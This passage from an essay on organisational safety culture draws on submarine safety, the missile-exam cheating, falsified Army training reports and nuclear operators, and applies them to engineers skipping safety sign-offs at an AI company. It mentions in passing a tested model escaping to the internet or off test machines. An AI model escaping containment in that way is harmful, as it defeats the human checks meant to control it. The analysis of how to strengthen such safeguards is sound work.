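In Tyler's theory, employees who identify with their organisation follow its rules. Other researchers have studied employees who break the rules for the same reason. Elizabeth Morrison (2006) called it pro-social rule breaking when an employee deliberately breaks a rule in the interest of the organisation or the people it serves. According to Dahling and colleagues, she found that employees do this to work more efficiently or to help a colleague, among other reasons. The engineer who starts her test without a signature so that the team will have its results in the morning could claim both motives.

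Breaking a rule in this way can be harmless or even admirable, for example when a nurse ignores a form to get a patient a blanket. Researchers use a separate term, unethical pro-organisational behaviour, for misconduct meant to benefit the employer, which is the subject of the article *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*. Breaking a safety rule at an AI company can fit either description. The person who skips the check sees it as a minor shortcut for the good of the team, but if the model then reaches the internet, outsiders bear much of the harm.

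The surveys of employees would not have detected this danger. Tyler says he assumes a company whose leaders want employees to follow the rules, and leaves aside leaders who create an unethical climate for their own profit. More ordinary leaders fall between the two, wanting the rules followed but also wanting the product released on time. An employee who believes that disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified would score high on legitimacy, but like the engineer who is loyal to her leader, she would probably skip the signature if her supervisor told her to.

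Resentment can also lead to breaches. Tyler notes that employees may not see stealing from their employer as immoral if they think it restores fairness. An engineer who believes the company broke its promises about safety might feel the same way about skipping its paperwork. She would leave the same gaps in the log as the loyal engineer, but building loyalty would help only with her breaches and might make the loyal engineer's worse.

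### From fifty cents to a product launch

Participants in the traffic-light task gave up about 50 cents by following the rule. The experiment shows that most people will give up that much rather than break an arbitrary rule, but it does not show how much more they would give up. Engel's results suggest that people comply less when a rule costs them more. When everyone else in the group complied, 66 per cent of participants followed the most lenient rule, which cost them 7 units of income, and 44 per cent followed the strictest, which cost them 43. A launch can involve far more money than any university could offer participants, as well as promotions and reputations. However, a real safety rule has a purpose, and people may feel much more strongly about letting a dangerous model escape than about running a red light on a screen.

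The participants also lacked reasons that skilled staff have for breaking rules. The rule in the experiments had no purpose, so no one could claim to know better. An engineer may have good grounds for thinking that a particular check is redundant, and her expertise makes that judgement more persuasive to her and her colleagues. She also makes the decision repeatedly and sees each time that nothing went wrong. Most of the experiments involved one decision or a few in a row, and Gächter and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how compliance changes when people can repeatedly observe one another.

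The largest gap, however, is that a safety rule can require much higher compliance than what counts as high in an experiment. For an experiment, 65 per cent compliance without any penalty is high. But suppose ten engineers each run one test, each decides independently whether to follow the rule, and one unchecked test is enough to let a model out. At 65 per cent compliance, the chance that all ten wait for the signature is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. It rises to about 8 per cent at 78 per cent compliance, the rate under the strong penalty, and to only 60 per cent at 95 per cent compliance. Engineers who work together also do not decide independently, so the first visible breach makes the next one more likely.

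## Submarine safety, missile crews and army officers in the United States

Armed forces spend years teaching duty and loyalty to recruits who often live and work together. If norms can produce the near-perfect compliance that some safety rules need, they ought to do so there. Results in the US military vary widely. The Navy's submarine safety programme has an outstanding record, but nuclear missile officers shared exam answers for two years, and army officers told researchers that they often signed for training that never happened.

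### How SUBSAFE works

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, and all 129 people aboard died. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a committee of Congress that the Navy thinks at least one pipe joint gave way and water flooded the engine room. In the Navy's account, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

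Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this did not delay the vessel, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022) lists schedule pressure and a lack of proper approvals among the failings behind the loss. An engineer faces the same combination when a deadline is close and a required form is unsigned.

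Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the deliberately narrow purpose of keeping water out of a submarine and making sure it can recover if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy draws a boundary around the parts that matter for flooding and recovery, and anyone who works on a submarine has to know whether a job falls inside it.

For work inside the boundary, SUBSAFE requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms and test results, signed by the person who did the work. Without it the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. If a welder with thirty years' experience makes a perfect joint but loses the form, the joint has no basis for certification. SUBSAFE therefore does not let skilled people excuse missing evidence by saying that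 their work is sound, an excuse that comes easily to them and may well be true.

Three separate offices share control. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. The technical authority sets the engineering standards, and only its specialists can approve a departure from them, after identifying the risk. The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three offices can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. This differs from stop authority because ordinary workers do not hold the power, but it prevents the programme manager, who has a deadline to meet, from approving the submarine alone.

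Auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They also examine how shipyards, engineering offices and Navy headquarters operate.

The programme also appeals to conscience. In yearly training, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. According to slides from the U.S. Navy, everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals has to attend SUBSAFE training and pass an exam. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on each submarine's trials, so their own safety depends on the joints.

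### Submarine losses before and after 1963

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years between the start of SUBSAFE and his testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed anyway. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

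Luck is a poor explanation for this change. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been roughly 1 in 40,000 if losses occur independently.

It is much harder to show that culture made the difference. The Navy changed its designs, materials, tests, paperwork and organisation along with its training, and better pipes might have prevented most of the floods regardless of what the workers believed. The earlier period also begins with the primitive boats of the First World War. The figures are raw counts, not adjusted for the number of submarines or their time at sea, so they cannot show whether losses were already becoming rarer before Thresher.

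SUBSAFE's own history gives another reason for caution, because the Navy still needed someone to check the staff's work, whatever norms they held by the mid-1980s. Audits and a number of equipment failures in that period led the Navy to appoint a group of senior experts to review the programme. They found that past success had encouraged complacency and that staff were beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Navy had founded the programme to prevent this kind of normalisation of deviance. The problem could not be seen in the record of losses, because no certified submarine had sunk. It was exposed partly through audits by the independent safety office, which the Navy had set up in 1985 to strengthen compliance.

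Sullivan spoke for the programme and was responsible for its technical requirements, so he had reason to present it well, though he volunteered this lapse. Nobody seems to have interviewed shipyard workers about it as frankly as investigators later questioned missile crews and army officers.

### Cheating on the missile exams

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana controls 150 nuclear missiles. Its launch officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90 per cent to pass, so they could get three questions wrong. But commanders wanted perfect scores, and Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that test scores alone had in some cases decided promotions (U.S. Air Force, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials*, 2014). When most colleagues score 100, a single mistake can put a competent officer at the bottom of the list.

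Officers dealt with this by sending each other the answers. Burns reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014) that the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013 and centred on four officers whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians". The Air Force discovered it when agents investigating illegal drugs found test material on officers' phones. It implicated 100 officers and later cleared nine of them. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so the remaining 91 made up nearly half.

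By then the main investigation had confirmed 79 cases, which Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* broke down by what each officer did. Twenty-eight officers both sent and received answers, four only sent them, and 39 received answers or other test information. Three asked for help and didn't get it, and five knew about the cheating but did not report it. James said things could have gone very differently if even one person had spoken up.

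The missile officers who cheated apparently knew their jobs. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear forces, said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. The military news service DVIDS reported that when the Air Force retested all its missile crews in January 2014, 97 of the first 100 officers passed, in line with past results. Pressure for perfect scores had led the cheating officers to break a rule about honesty even though they were already competent.

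Loyalty made the cheating easier. Wilson said people had believed they were helping somebody. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the investigators' finding that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping crew members who might fall short. In the investigators' survey, 60 per cent of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew about improper behaviour, and another 10 per cent declined to answer. Instructors at the training base in California had already led students to expect help with tests. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, thought they had probably adopted the standards they found on arrival, which is what Simon's docile recruit would have done.

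Wilson explained the scandal more simply, saying it would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre, three of whom were also under investigation over drugs. They may well have made cheating at Malmstrom much worse. But they could not have supplied answers to dozens of colleagues for two years unless those colleagues wanted the answers and kept quiet.

The Air Force reported no cheating at its two other missile bases, which would support Wilson's account if investigators had examined those bases as thoroughly as Malmstrom. But they had text messages at Malmstrom, while at the other bases they relied on interviews and on asking each crew member to declare any knowledge of cheating. Anyone who admitted to cheating would have faced discipline, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that nobody cheated. Official reviews could also miss the problem. PBS NewsHour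 reported that a review in April 2013 had rated the nuclear force well while the cheating was under way.

Malmstrom is a weaker test of professional identity than it may seem from the fact that the crews were military officers. Investigators described a widespread feeling among missile crews that they did not want to be there, and none of the 15 trainees in one discussion wanted to be a missile officer. Akerlof and Kranton would call many of these people outsiders. The Air Force had taught them "Integrity First" as a core value but had not persuaded them that the job was worth having.

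### Signing for training that never took place

The army officers in *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) identified much more strongly with their profession. Wong and Gerras were retired officers who taught or did research at the US Army War College. To learn what officers did when the Army required more of them than they could do, they held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains and majors at army bases, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

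The problem was already old. In Wong (2002), in *Stifled Innovation*, he had set out the training that higher headquarters required of a company commander, typically a captain. After weekends, holidays and other unavailable days, the year had

365 − 109 = 256 days for training.

Army regulations and orders from various headquarters contained more than 100 training requirements. About 254 days of the required training related to the unit's mission, and another 43 covered subjects such as sexual harassment and health benefits, so the total was

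254 + 43 = 297 days.

A commander was therefore 41 days short and could complete at most about 86 per cent of the required training. Halving the non-mission training would still leave her about 20 days short. Removing all of it would leave two days a year for training she chose herself.

These totals are approximate, since one exercise may satisfy several requirements and some units train at weekends. But army inspectors reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to Wong and Gerras, the inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks in the cycle that prepares units for deployment.

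Wong had already learned in 2002 that commanders quietly dropped or shortened some training. Wong and Gerras later asked what those commanders reported to their superiors. Officers usually denied at first that they had ever sent a false report, but about 20 minutes into a discussion they would start to talk about "fudging" and "checking the box". One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another said that a quarter's training on sexual assault consisted of a single sentence over the radio. Officers also routinely made up dates for counselling sessions they had never held, taking care to avoid weekends.

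The people who received these reports often knew they were unreliable, because they had sent similar ones themselves. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". Headquarters could report that every unit had complied, commanders could get on with their work, and nobody had to decide which requirements to abolish.

These officers cared about honesty, or at least believed they did. In an army survey of more than 20,000 members, 93 per cent said that the Army's values, which include duty, loyalty, honour and integrity, matched their own. Wong and Gerras explain the contradiction by ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time she signs for a session that did not take place, but by the fiftieth time she may see her signature as just a way to get the form accepted. Clicking a box is also easier than lying to her superior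 in person.

Some officers lied out of a sense of duty to their soldiers. One captain changed the details of a bomb blast in a medical report because he feared the Army would otherwise evacuate a lieutenant his troops needed. He felt he owed this to the soldiers' parents.

Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count how many officers had lied, and they chose which remarks to print. Their evidence therefore cannot show what share of reports were false. The officers' accounts still carry some weight, because officers have little reason to invent stories that could damage their careers. Also, if units cannot complete the training and reports nearly always show that they have, many reports must be wrong. The problem also predates the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, since an Army War College study found inaccurate reporting to be rampant in 1970.

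### Why the rules held in one programme and failed in the others

All of these people worked in organisations that taught duty and loyalty, so the teaching alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. The organisations differed a good deal in their rules and in how they checked whether people followed them.

| | SUBSAFE | Missile exams | Army training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Many, all about flooding and recovery | Few | More than 100 training requirements, on many subjects |
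| Feasibility | Achievable if the submarine can wait | A pass was achievable; a perfect score every time was not | About 297 days of training in 256 days |
| Verification | Signed records of the work, with independent audits | Test scores, with little check on how officers got them | Mostly the officer's own word |
| Admitting a failure | A formal route for waivers and objections | Officers feared that any error could end their careers | Rarely an option |

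The number of rules matters less than it may seem. SUBSAFE has a thick manual, while missile officers had only to sit their exams honestly and still cheated. A long list does harm when nobody has time to complete it, as in the Army, or when people can no longer tell which items matter. Army officers told Wong and Gerras that they reported casualties promptly and accurately because they knew what those reports were for. But once lying about trivial rules becomes normal, each person decides alone which rules are trivial, and the officers disagreed about which other reports they could safely falsify. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental gunshot if nobody was hurt, and others considered that a serious breach.

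SUBSAFE differs more clearly from the other two cases in that its requirements are feasible. They are strict, but the Navy can meet them by keeping the submarine in port for longer. At Malmstrom and in the Army, superiors asked for something that honest people could not reliably deliver, and punished them for falling short. Malmstrom's official pass mark was reasonable, but the unofficial standard was perfection.

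SUBSAFE and the Army both rely on signatures, but their verification differs in kind as well as in amount. A shipyard worker's signature comes with a test result or a weld record that someone from another office may examine, whereas an army officer often signed only a statement that an event had occurred. Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army check minor requirements by sampling or audits and rely on an officer's word only for serious matters. The engineer's sign-off form, which nobody reads, is closer to the Army's system. To bring it closer to SUBSAFE, her company could have the security team attach a network test result to each form and have people outside the launch team inspect some of the forms and results.

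The Army needed a shorter list as well as better checking. If inspectors had visited every unit while the list stayed the same length, they would have found failures everywhere, and commanders would have had more reason to hide them well. An AI company that adds a form after every incident and never drops one could end up in the same position.

An officer who has missed a requirement will report it truthfully if *pF* + *D* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that a false report is exposed, *F* is the penalty for exposure, *D* is her inner cost of lying, and *G* is what she would lose by telling the truth. Suppose an honest report would cost her $20,000 in career prospects, while a false one has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost her $500,000. The expected penalty for lying is $5,000, so she tells the truth only if *D* exceeds $15,000. If her superiors become twice as harsh about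 missed requirements, honesty costs her $40,000 and *D* has to exceed $35,000. If they accept the news calmly, *G* is close to zero and she has no reason to lie.

Harsh punishment for mistakes can therefore make people less honest even when their values have not changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that missile crews told James the system felt "very punitive", with severe punishment for anything short of perfection and few rewards for good work. One army officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent attendance at a required class would look like a bad leader, because every other commander claimed to have met the requirement. Under SUBSAFE, someone who cannot meet a standard can ask the technical authority for a waiver, and the certifying official must discuss any dissenting opinions before approving the submarine. Sullivan described these procedures but gave no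 evidence about how the Navy treats the people who use them, so this part of the comparison is the least certain.

The Air Force drew a similar lesson from Malmstrom. It made the monthly tests pass or fail, so that a score of 93 no longer counted against anyone, and planned to judge crews more by how they worked in the field. It also removed nine commanders for failing to supervise their officers, though none of the nine had taken part in the cheating, and the wing commander resigned.

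### Discipline as a rival explanation

One could object that none of this evidence isolates the effect of norms, because military discipline rests on punishment. Officers can face a court-martial, and the Air Force did not rule that out for the missile officers who had cheated. A sailor who fills in a SUBSAFE form correctly may be motivated by the loss of Thresher or by fear of his captain.

The objection is sound for SUBSAFE, whose safety record does not show what would happen if the Navy removed the audits and penalties. The objection is weaker for civil servants and private contractors, who do much of the work and are not subject to ordinary military discipline, though they can still lose their jobs or contracts.

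The two failures need a different explanation, because people broke the rules despite both the threat of punishment and the teaching of duty. The heavy penalties were unlikely, since the Air Force found the cheats only through a drugs inquiry and army headquarters was reluctant to expose reports that it wanted to believe. The smaller penalties for an imperfect score or an incomplete report were almost certain. Officers who felt a duty to be honest also felt duties to their crews and soldiers, and many of them resolved the conflict by deciding that the form did not count. An AI company has far weaker penalties and much less time to teach duty, so it has less margin for rules that its staff cannot follow or failures that they dare not report. Operators of civilian nuclear power stations are a closer comparison, since they manage a severe hazard without courts-martial.

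## Nuclear power operators in the United States and Japan

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities responded by founding a private institute to inspect one another's plants. Japanese utilities used similar technology and professed the same commitment to safety. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that TEPCO and its regulators could have prevented the accident, and the commission's chairman blamed Japanese culture.

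### How INPO inspects its members

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 and pay for it, though no law required them to do either. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes Three Mile Island as the industry's first significant wake-up call, which exposed problems with hardware, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. The companies that INPO judges also govern it, because members elect its board. At the time of NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the 14 directors were 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities.

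INPO sends a team to inspect each plant, and many of the inspectors have run reactors, so they know where to look. When a team finds a large enough gap between what a plant does and what it should do, it writes up an "area for improvement", as an INPO representative explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Between visits, INPO collects data ranging from single components to the number of unplanned events. With these data, a station with three reactors can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

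*Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* (Reliabilityweb) describes an annual INPO conference for chief executives and senior nuclear managers. In a closed session, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of performers from best to worst, so someone comes last even if the whole industry has improved. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) adds that chief executives must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations.

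A ranking can easily backfire, as exam scores did among the missile officers at Malmstrom. INPO's ranking is harder to cheat because people from outside the plant do much of the assessment. But the plants supply some of the data, and a manager who dreads the closed session has a reason to make her figures look better than they are.

INPO keeps its evaluations private, so a plant manager can admit a weakness to the inspectors without revealing it to newspapers or investors. But outsiders cannot check whether bad evaluations lead to repairs. As a result, much of what the public knows about INPO comes from people with a stake in it.

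In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of this system and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the executives' sense that each company's future depended on all the others, since another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Rees called the result communitarian regulation and devoted a chapter to the "industrial morality" behind it.

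### Shame, insurance and the regulator

Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the oil industry in 2010 that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. The difference may reflect INPO's influence, since only the reactors belonged to it, but Morris had good reason to watch them more closely anyway because an accident at a reactor could ruin the company.

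In the inequality *pF* + *D* > *G*, the shame of coming last is part of the penalty *F*, and inspections raise *p*. INPO therefore works at first like enforcement, with embarrassment in place of a fine. Executives may later hold themselves to the standard even when no inspection is due, as the soldiers in *The American Soldier* came to do, but the ranking alone does not show that they have.

American reactor owners also had a financial reason to monitor one another's safety. Price-Anderson, a federal law on nuclear liability, makes them share the cost of a serious accident at any one reactor. Suppose 40 companies would split a $10 billion bill equally, and one of them could save $2 million by skipping maintenance that reduces the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. Skipping it would add $10 million to the industry's expected costs, but the company's share would be only $250,000, so a company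 that considered nothing else would skip the work. The other 39 would bear the remaining $9.75 million, which gives them a strong reason to pay for inspectors. In practice, the company would also lose its plant in an accident, so its own incentive to do the maintenance is stronger than in this example.

Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, treats this shared liability as the reason INPO exists in his blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than …*. He also writes that insuring an American plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible. If so, membership is formally voluntary but required in practice. The need for insurance explains why companies join, but it explains less well why they improve afterwards, unless insurers also look at INPO's evaluations. According to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), the US commission on the Deepwater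 Horizon oil spill considered such a link for offshore drilling, in which a body modelled on INPO might pass its evaluations to insurers and regulators.

The timing is evidence against a purely financial explanation. The utilities were already liable for one another's accidents before Three Mile Island, yet they had not founded anything like INPO. Devanney says they were late to understand their position. A penalty has little effect on people who think they will never have to pay it, and the accident apparently made the utilities think a disaster was more likely.

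INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with legal powers that INPO lacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that often criticises the industry, credits NRC interventions with restoring a positive safety culture at several plants, which suggests that peer pressure had not been enough at those plants. William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since he wanted any equivalent for oil drilling to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

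Later results cannot show how much each influence contributed. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, reports 20 years of consistent improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's rules that focused attention on the largest risks. All of these affected the same plants at the same time, and no group of American reactors went without them. The improvement is good evidence that the combination works, but not that shame would work alone.

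New companies may offer a better test. In April 2026, Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining INPO. One developer of new reactors, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Start-ups have less reason than the utilities of 1979 had to feel responsible for an industry they have just entered, and a ranking shames only people who care what their peers think.

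AI companies also differ from the founders of INPO in how another company's accident affects them. None of the AI laws covered earlier makes one developer pay for another's accident. A disaster at one company could still lead to hostile laws for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to a rival. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could help a weaker utility without losing business to it.

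### The cultural explanation of Fukushima

Japanese utilities depended on one another too. After the accident at Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down all its nuclear plants, including those that had come through the tsunami safely. Before the accident, the companies had not acted on this shared danger, so shared danger alone does not make an industry police its members.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami destroyed the backup generators. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, chaired the ten-member parliamentary commission that investigated the accident. Its 641-page report, produced in six months, drew on interviews with 1,167 people. In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, devotion to "sticking with the program", groupism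 and insularity.

Together with what Kurokawa said in Associated Press' *AP Interview*, the preface amounts to the following argument:

1. The accident was preventable, because evidence of the tsunami risk had been clear since at least 2006 and officials brushed it aside.
2. Officials and managers failed to act because they deferred to authority, protected their own group and did not challenge existing plans.
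3. They had learned these habits from Japanese society, where employees took lifetime jobs for granted, retired officials moved into plum jobs, and one party had governed for half a century.
4. Other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same, so the fundamental cause was the culture and not the individuals.

Few people dispute that TEPCO could have prevented the accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, concluded that TEPCO could have done so if both it and the regulator had followed international best practice.

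Obedience is a weaker explanation of TEPCO's conduct. The commission itself found that the company had put off action on tsunamis by presenting alternative scientific studies and lobbying its regulator, which does not fit well with reflexive obedience. Junior engineers may have kept quiet out of deference, but that does not explain why their superiors wanted delay.

Commercial interest is a more direct explanation. Protection against a tsunami costs money immediately, and the tsunami may never come. The regulators also let operators apply the rules voluntarily. Kurokawa and Meshkati (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge*, describe this as a textbook example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over the agency that oversees it that the agency serves the industry. Haruki Madarame, chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety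 Commission, told parliament in 2012 that while global standards improved "we wasted our time coming up with excuses". Kingston quotes the remark in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* and blames TEPCO and the regulator for mismanaging a whole range of risks.

A culture can also belong to an industry rather than a nation. Yoichi Funabashi, a former journalist who organised a separate private inquiry, blamed the culture of the "nuclear village", the close circle who ran and promoted nuclear power. He said its regulators "pretended to regulate", according to The World's *Three years after meltdowns, prominent Japanese critic says Fukushima accident …* (2014). On this account, different institutions in the same country could have produced a different culture.

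Critics also denied that the habits on Kurokawa's list were uniquely Japanese. In a discussion on an email forum at the University of Tokyo, Watanabe (2012) quoted the historian Naoko Shimazu, who objected that every society has them. The case of the American missile crews, who shared exam answers out of loyalty to one another, supports her objection. In the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi observed that Japan has attributed both its successes and its failures to the same national traits. If those traits explain both equally well, they cannot explain why a particular plant failed.

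Gerald Curtis, a specialist on Japan at Columbia University, wrote that blaming culture was "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains behaviour then nobody has to take responsibility. Kinmonth (2012) noted that blaming culture also lets other countries reassure themselves that nuclear power is safe outside Japan. A critic quoted in Asahi Shimbun's *Western media* said that people in Japan had likewise found it easier to blame Chernobyl on Soviet shortcomings than to question the safety of Japanese plants.

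The cultural passage was also missing from the Japanese version. According to a note in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the Japanese text is the official one and the English summary is a convenience for readers abroad. Tatsujiro Suzuki, vice-chairman of the government's Atomic Energy Commission, thought the commission seemed to be presenting itself differently at home and abroad. Kurokawa replied that he had made similar points elsewhere in the Japanese report. Nitta (2012), who had read parts of the Japanese report, found it strong on institutions and organisations. He also said a source had told him that Kurokawa held the cultural view before the inquiry began.

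Kurokawa had some defenders. Kasza (2012) agreed with much of the criticism but pointed out that a few Japanese people who defy the stereotype do not disprove a cultural explanation. He is right, because a culture can make silence more common without making it universal, and researchers have reported differences between airline crews of different countries. His defence works for the modest claim that Japanese habits made it somewhat harder to object, but not for the stronger claim, which excuses individuals, that almost anyone in the same post would have done the same.

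### Onagawa as a test

Another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, ran the Onagawa nuclear power station farther up the coast. The station had the same type of reactors and the same weak regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, but it was closer to the epicentre and faced a higher wave. *Onagawa* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014) compares the two stations.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tohoku Electric | TEPCO |
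| Distance from the epicentre | 123 km | About 183 km |
| Height of the tsunami | 14.3 m | 13.1 m |
| Height of the reactor site | 14.7 m | 10 m |
| Work on the site began | 1980 | 1967 |
| Outcome | Safe shutdown | Three meltdowns |

When Tohoku Electric planned the Onagawa plant, it estimated from surveys that past tsunamis in the region had averaged about 3 metres high. It built the plant at almost five times that height and kept checking the site as estimates rose. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO cut 25 metres off a natural 35-metre bluff, partly to save construction costs and partly to make it easier to bring in equipment. It then failed to act as the estimates rose, perhaps partly because each year without a large wave made the low site seem safer, which would be a case of normalisation of deviance.

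Ryu and Meshkati give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, vice-president of Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975. Hirai insisted on safety and joined a coastal research association because he worried about natural disasters. They argue that a strong safety culture formed around him. Workers knew what to do when a tsunami approached, and during the emergency head office supported the operators minute by minute.

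The comparison undermines the explanation based on national culture. Tohoku Electric's managers were also Japanese, worked for a large utility and answered to the same regulator, yet they built on higher ground. The comparison also shows that a company can take more safety precautions than a captured regulator requires.

Ryu and Meshkati's comparison of Onagawa with Fukushima Daiichi is much weaker evidence that TEPCO's company culture caused the meltdowns. The wave at Onagawa came within 40 centimetres of the height of the site, and one a metre higher might have caused a second disaster. A few people made the most important decision, the choice of site, decades earlier, so it is little evidence of how ordinary staff behaved in 2011. Onagawa was also the newer station, and its planners may have had better information. TEPCO also ran the nearby Fukushima Daini station, where operators improvised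 and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown after the tsunami damaged it.

*The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* helps with some of these doubts by comparing 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world. It identifies the elevation of the plant, the height of the sea wall, and the position and protection of the backup generators as the crucial factors early in the crisis. Japanese plants were poorly protected by international standards, so something about Japan did matter, whether its culture, its regulator or both. But protection varied considerably within Japan and elsewhere, and older plants and those of the largest utilities appeared especially exposed. Obedience does not explain the difference by age, and the largest utilities presumably had the most influence over their regulators.

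An organisation may also be careful about one hazard but not another. *Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station* (2020) traces the station's survival to separate nuclear, earthquake and tsunami safety cultures that developed over its lifetime. A company could run its reactors very carefully and still neglect the risk of a tsunami. Similarly, an AI company might test thoroughly whether its models can help with weapons but pay little attention to whether they can escape from the test machines.

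### The questioning attitude

Operators in Japan could often say that they had followed the rules. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year follow-up to Funabashi's inquiry, cites the excuse that "we kept the standards the government told us". This may have been true, but a plant that meets every standard is still exposed to any hazard the standards ignore.

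The nuclear industry expects everyone at a plant, however junior, to ask whether their work is safe and to speak up if they have doubts. It calls this norm the questioning attitude. Where the norm holds, employees have to justify keeping quiet about a doubt, whereas in most workplaces they have to justify challenging a senior colleague. Kurokawa and Meshkati similarly describe a good plant as one that encourages employees to ask questions, take a rigorous and prudent approach to their jobs, and talk openly with management.

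Suppose the engineer at the AI company finds the security team's signature on her form but notices that someone has since changed the network settings. She could start the test without breaking the rule, but if she had a questioning attitude, she would first ask whether the approval was still valid. A manager can hardly write a rule for every such case, so the nuclear industry wants a general habit of asking. But such a habit is much harder to audit than a signature.

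Investigators blamed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster partly on a poor safety culture, and governments and companies then tried to spread good safety habits internationally. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty from the 1990s, countries report on their own nuclear safety and review each other's reports at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The American report has a section on safety culture, and the latest edition, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a part contributed by INPO. The process resembles INPO's peer review of companies, but no international regulator can step in when a bad review fails to change a country's practices.

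The parliamentary commission found that Japan's nuclear industry had failed to absorb the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, despite years of international effort. Kurokawa and Meshkati see a similar resistance among American utilities, which they say have delayed some internationally accepted safety measures. The NRC expects plant owners to make it safe for workers to raise concerns, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found evidence that conditions inside the NRC were as bad as those at the troubled plants, or worse, and that its managers dismissed the signs. Employees learn more from seeing a colleague suffer for asking an awkward question than from being told that questions are welcome.

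## How norms moved to other firms, sectors and countries

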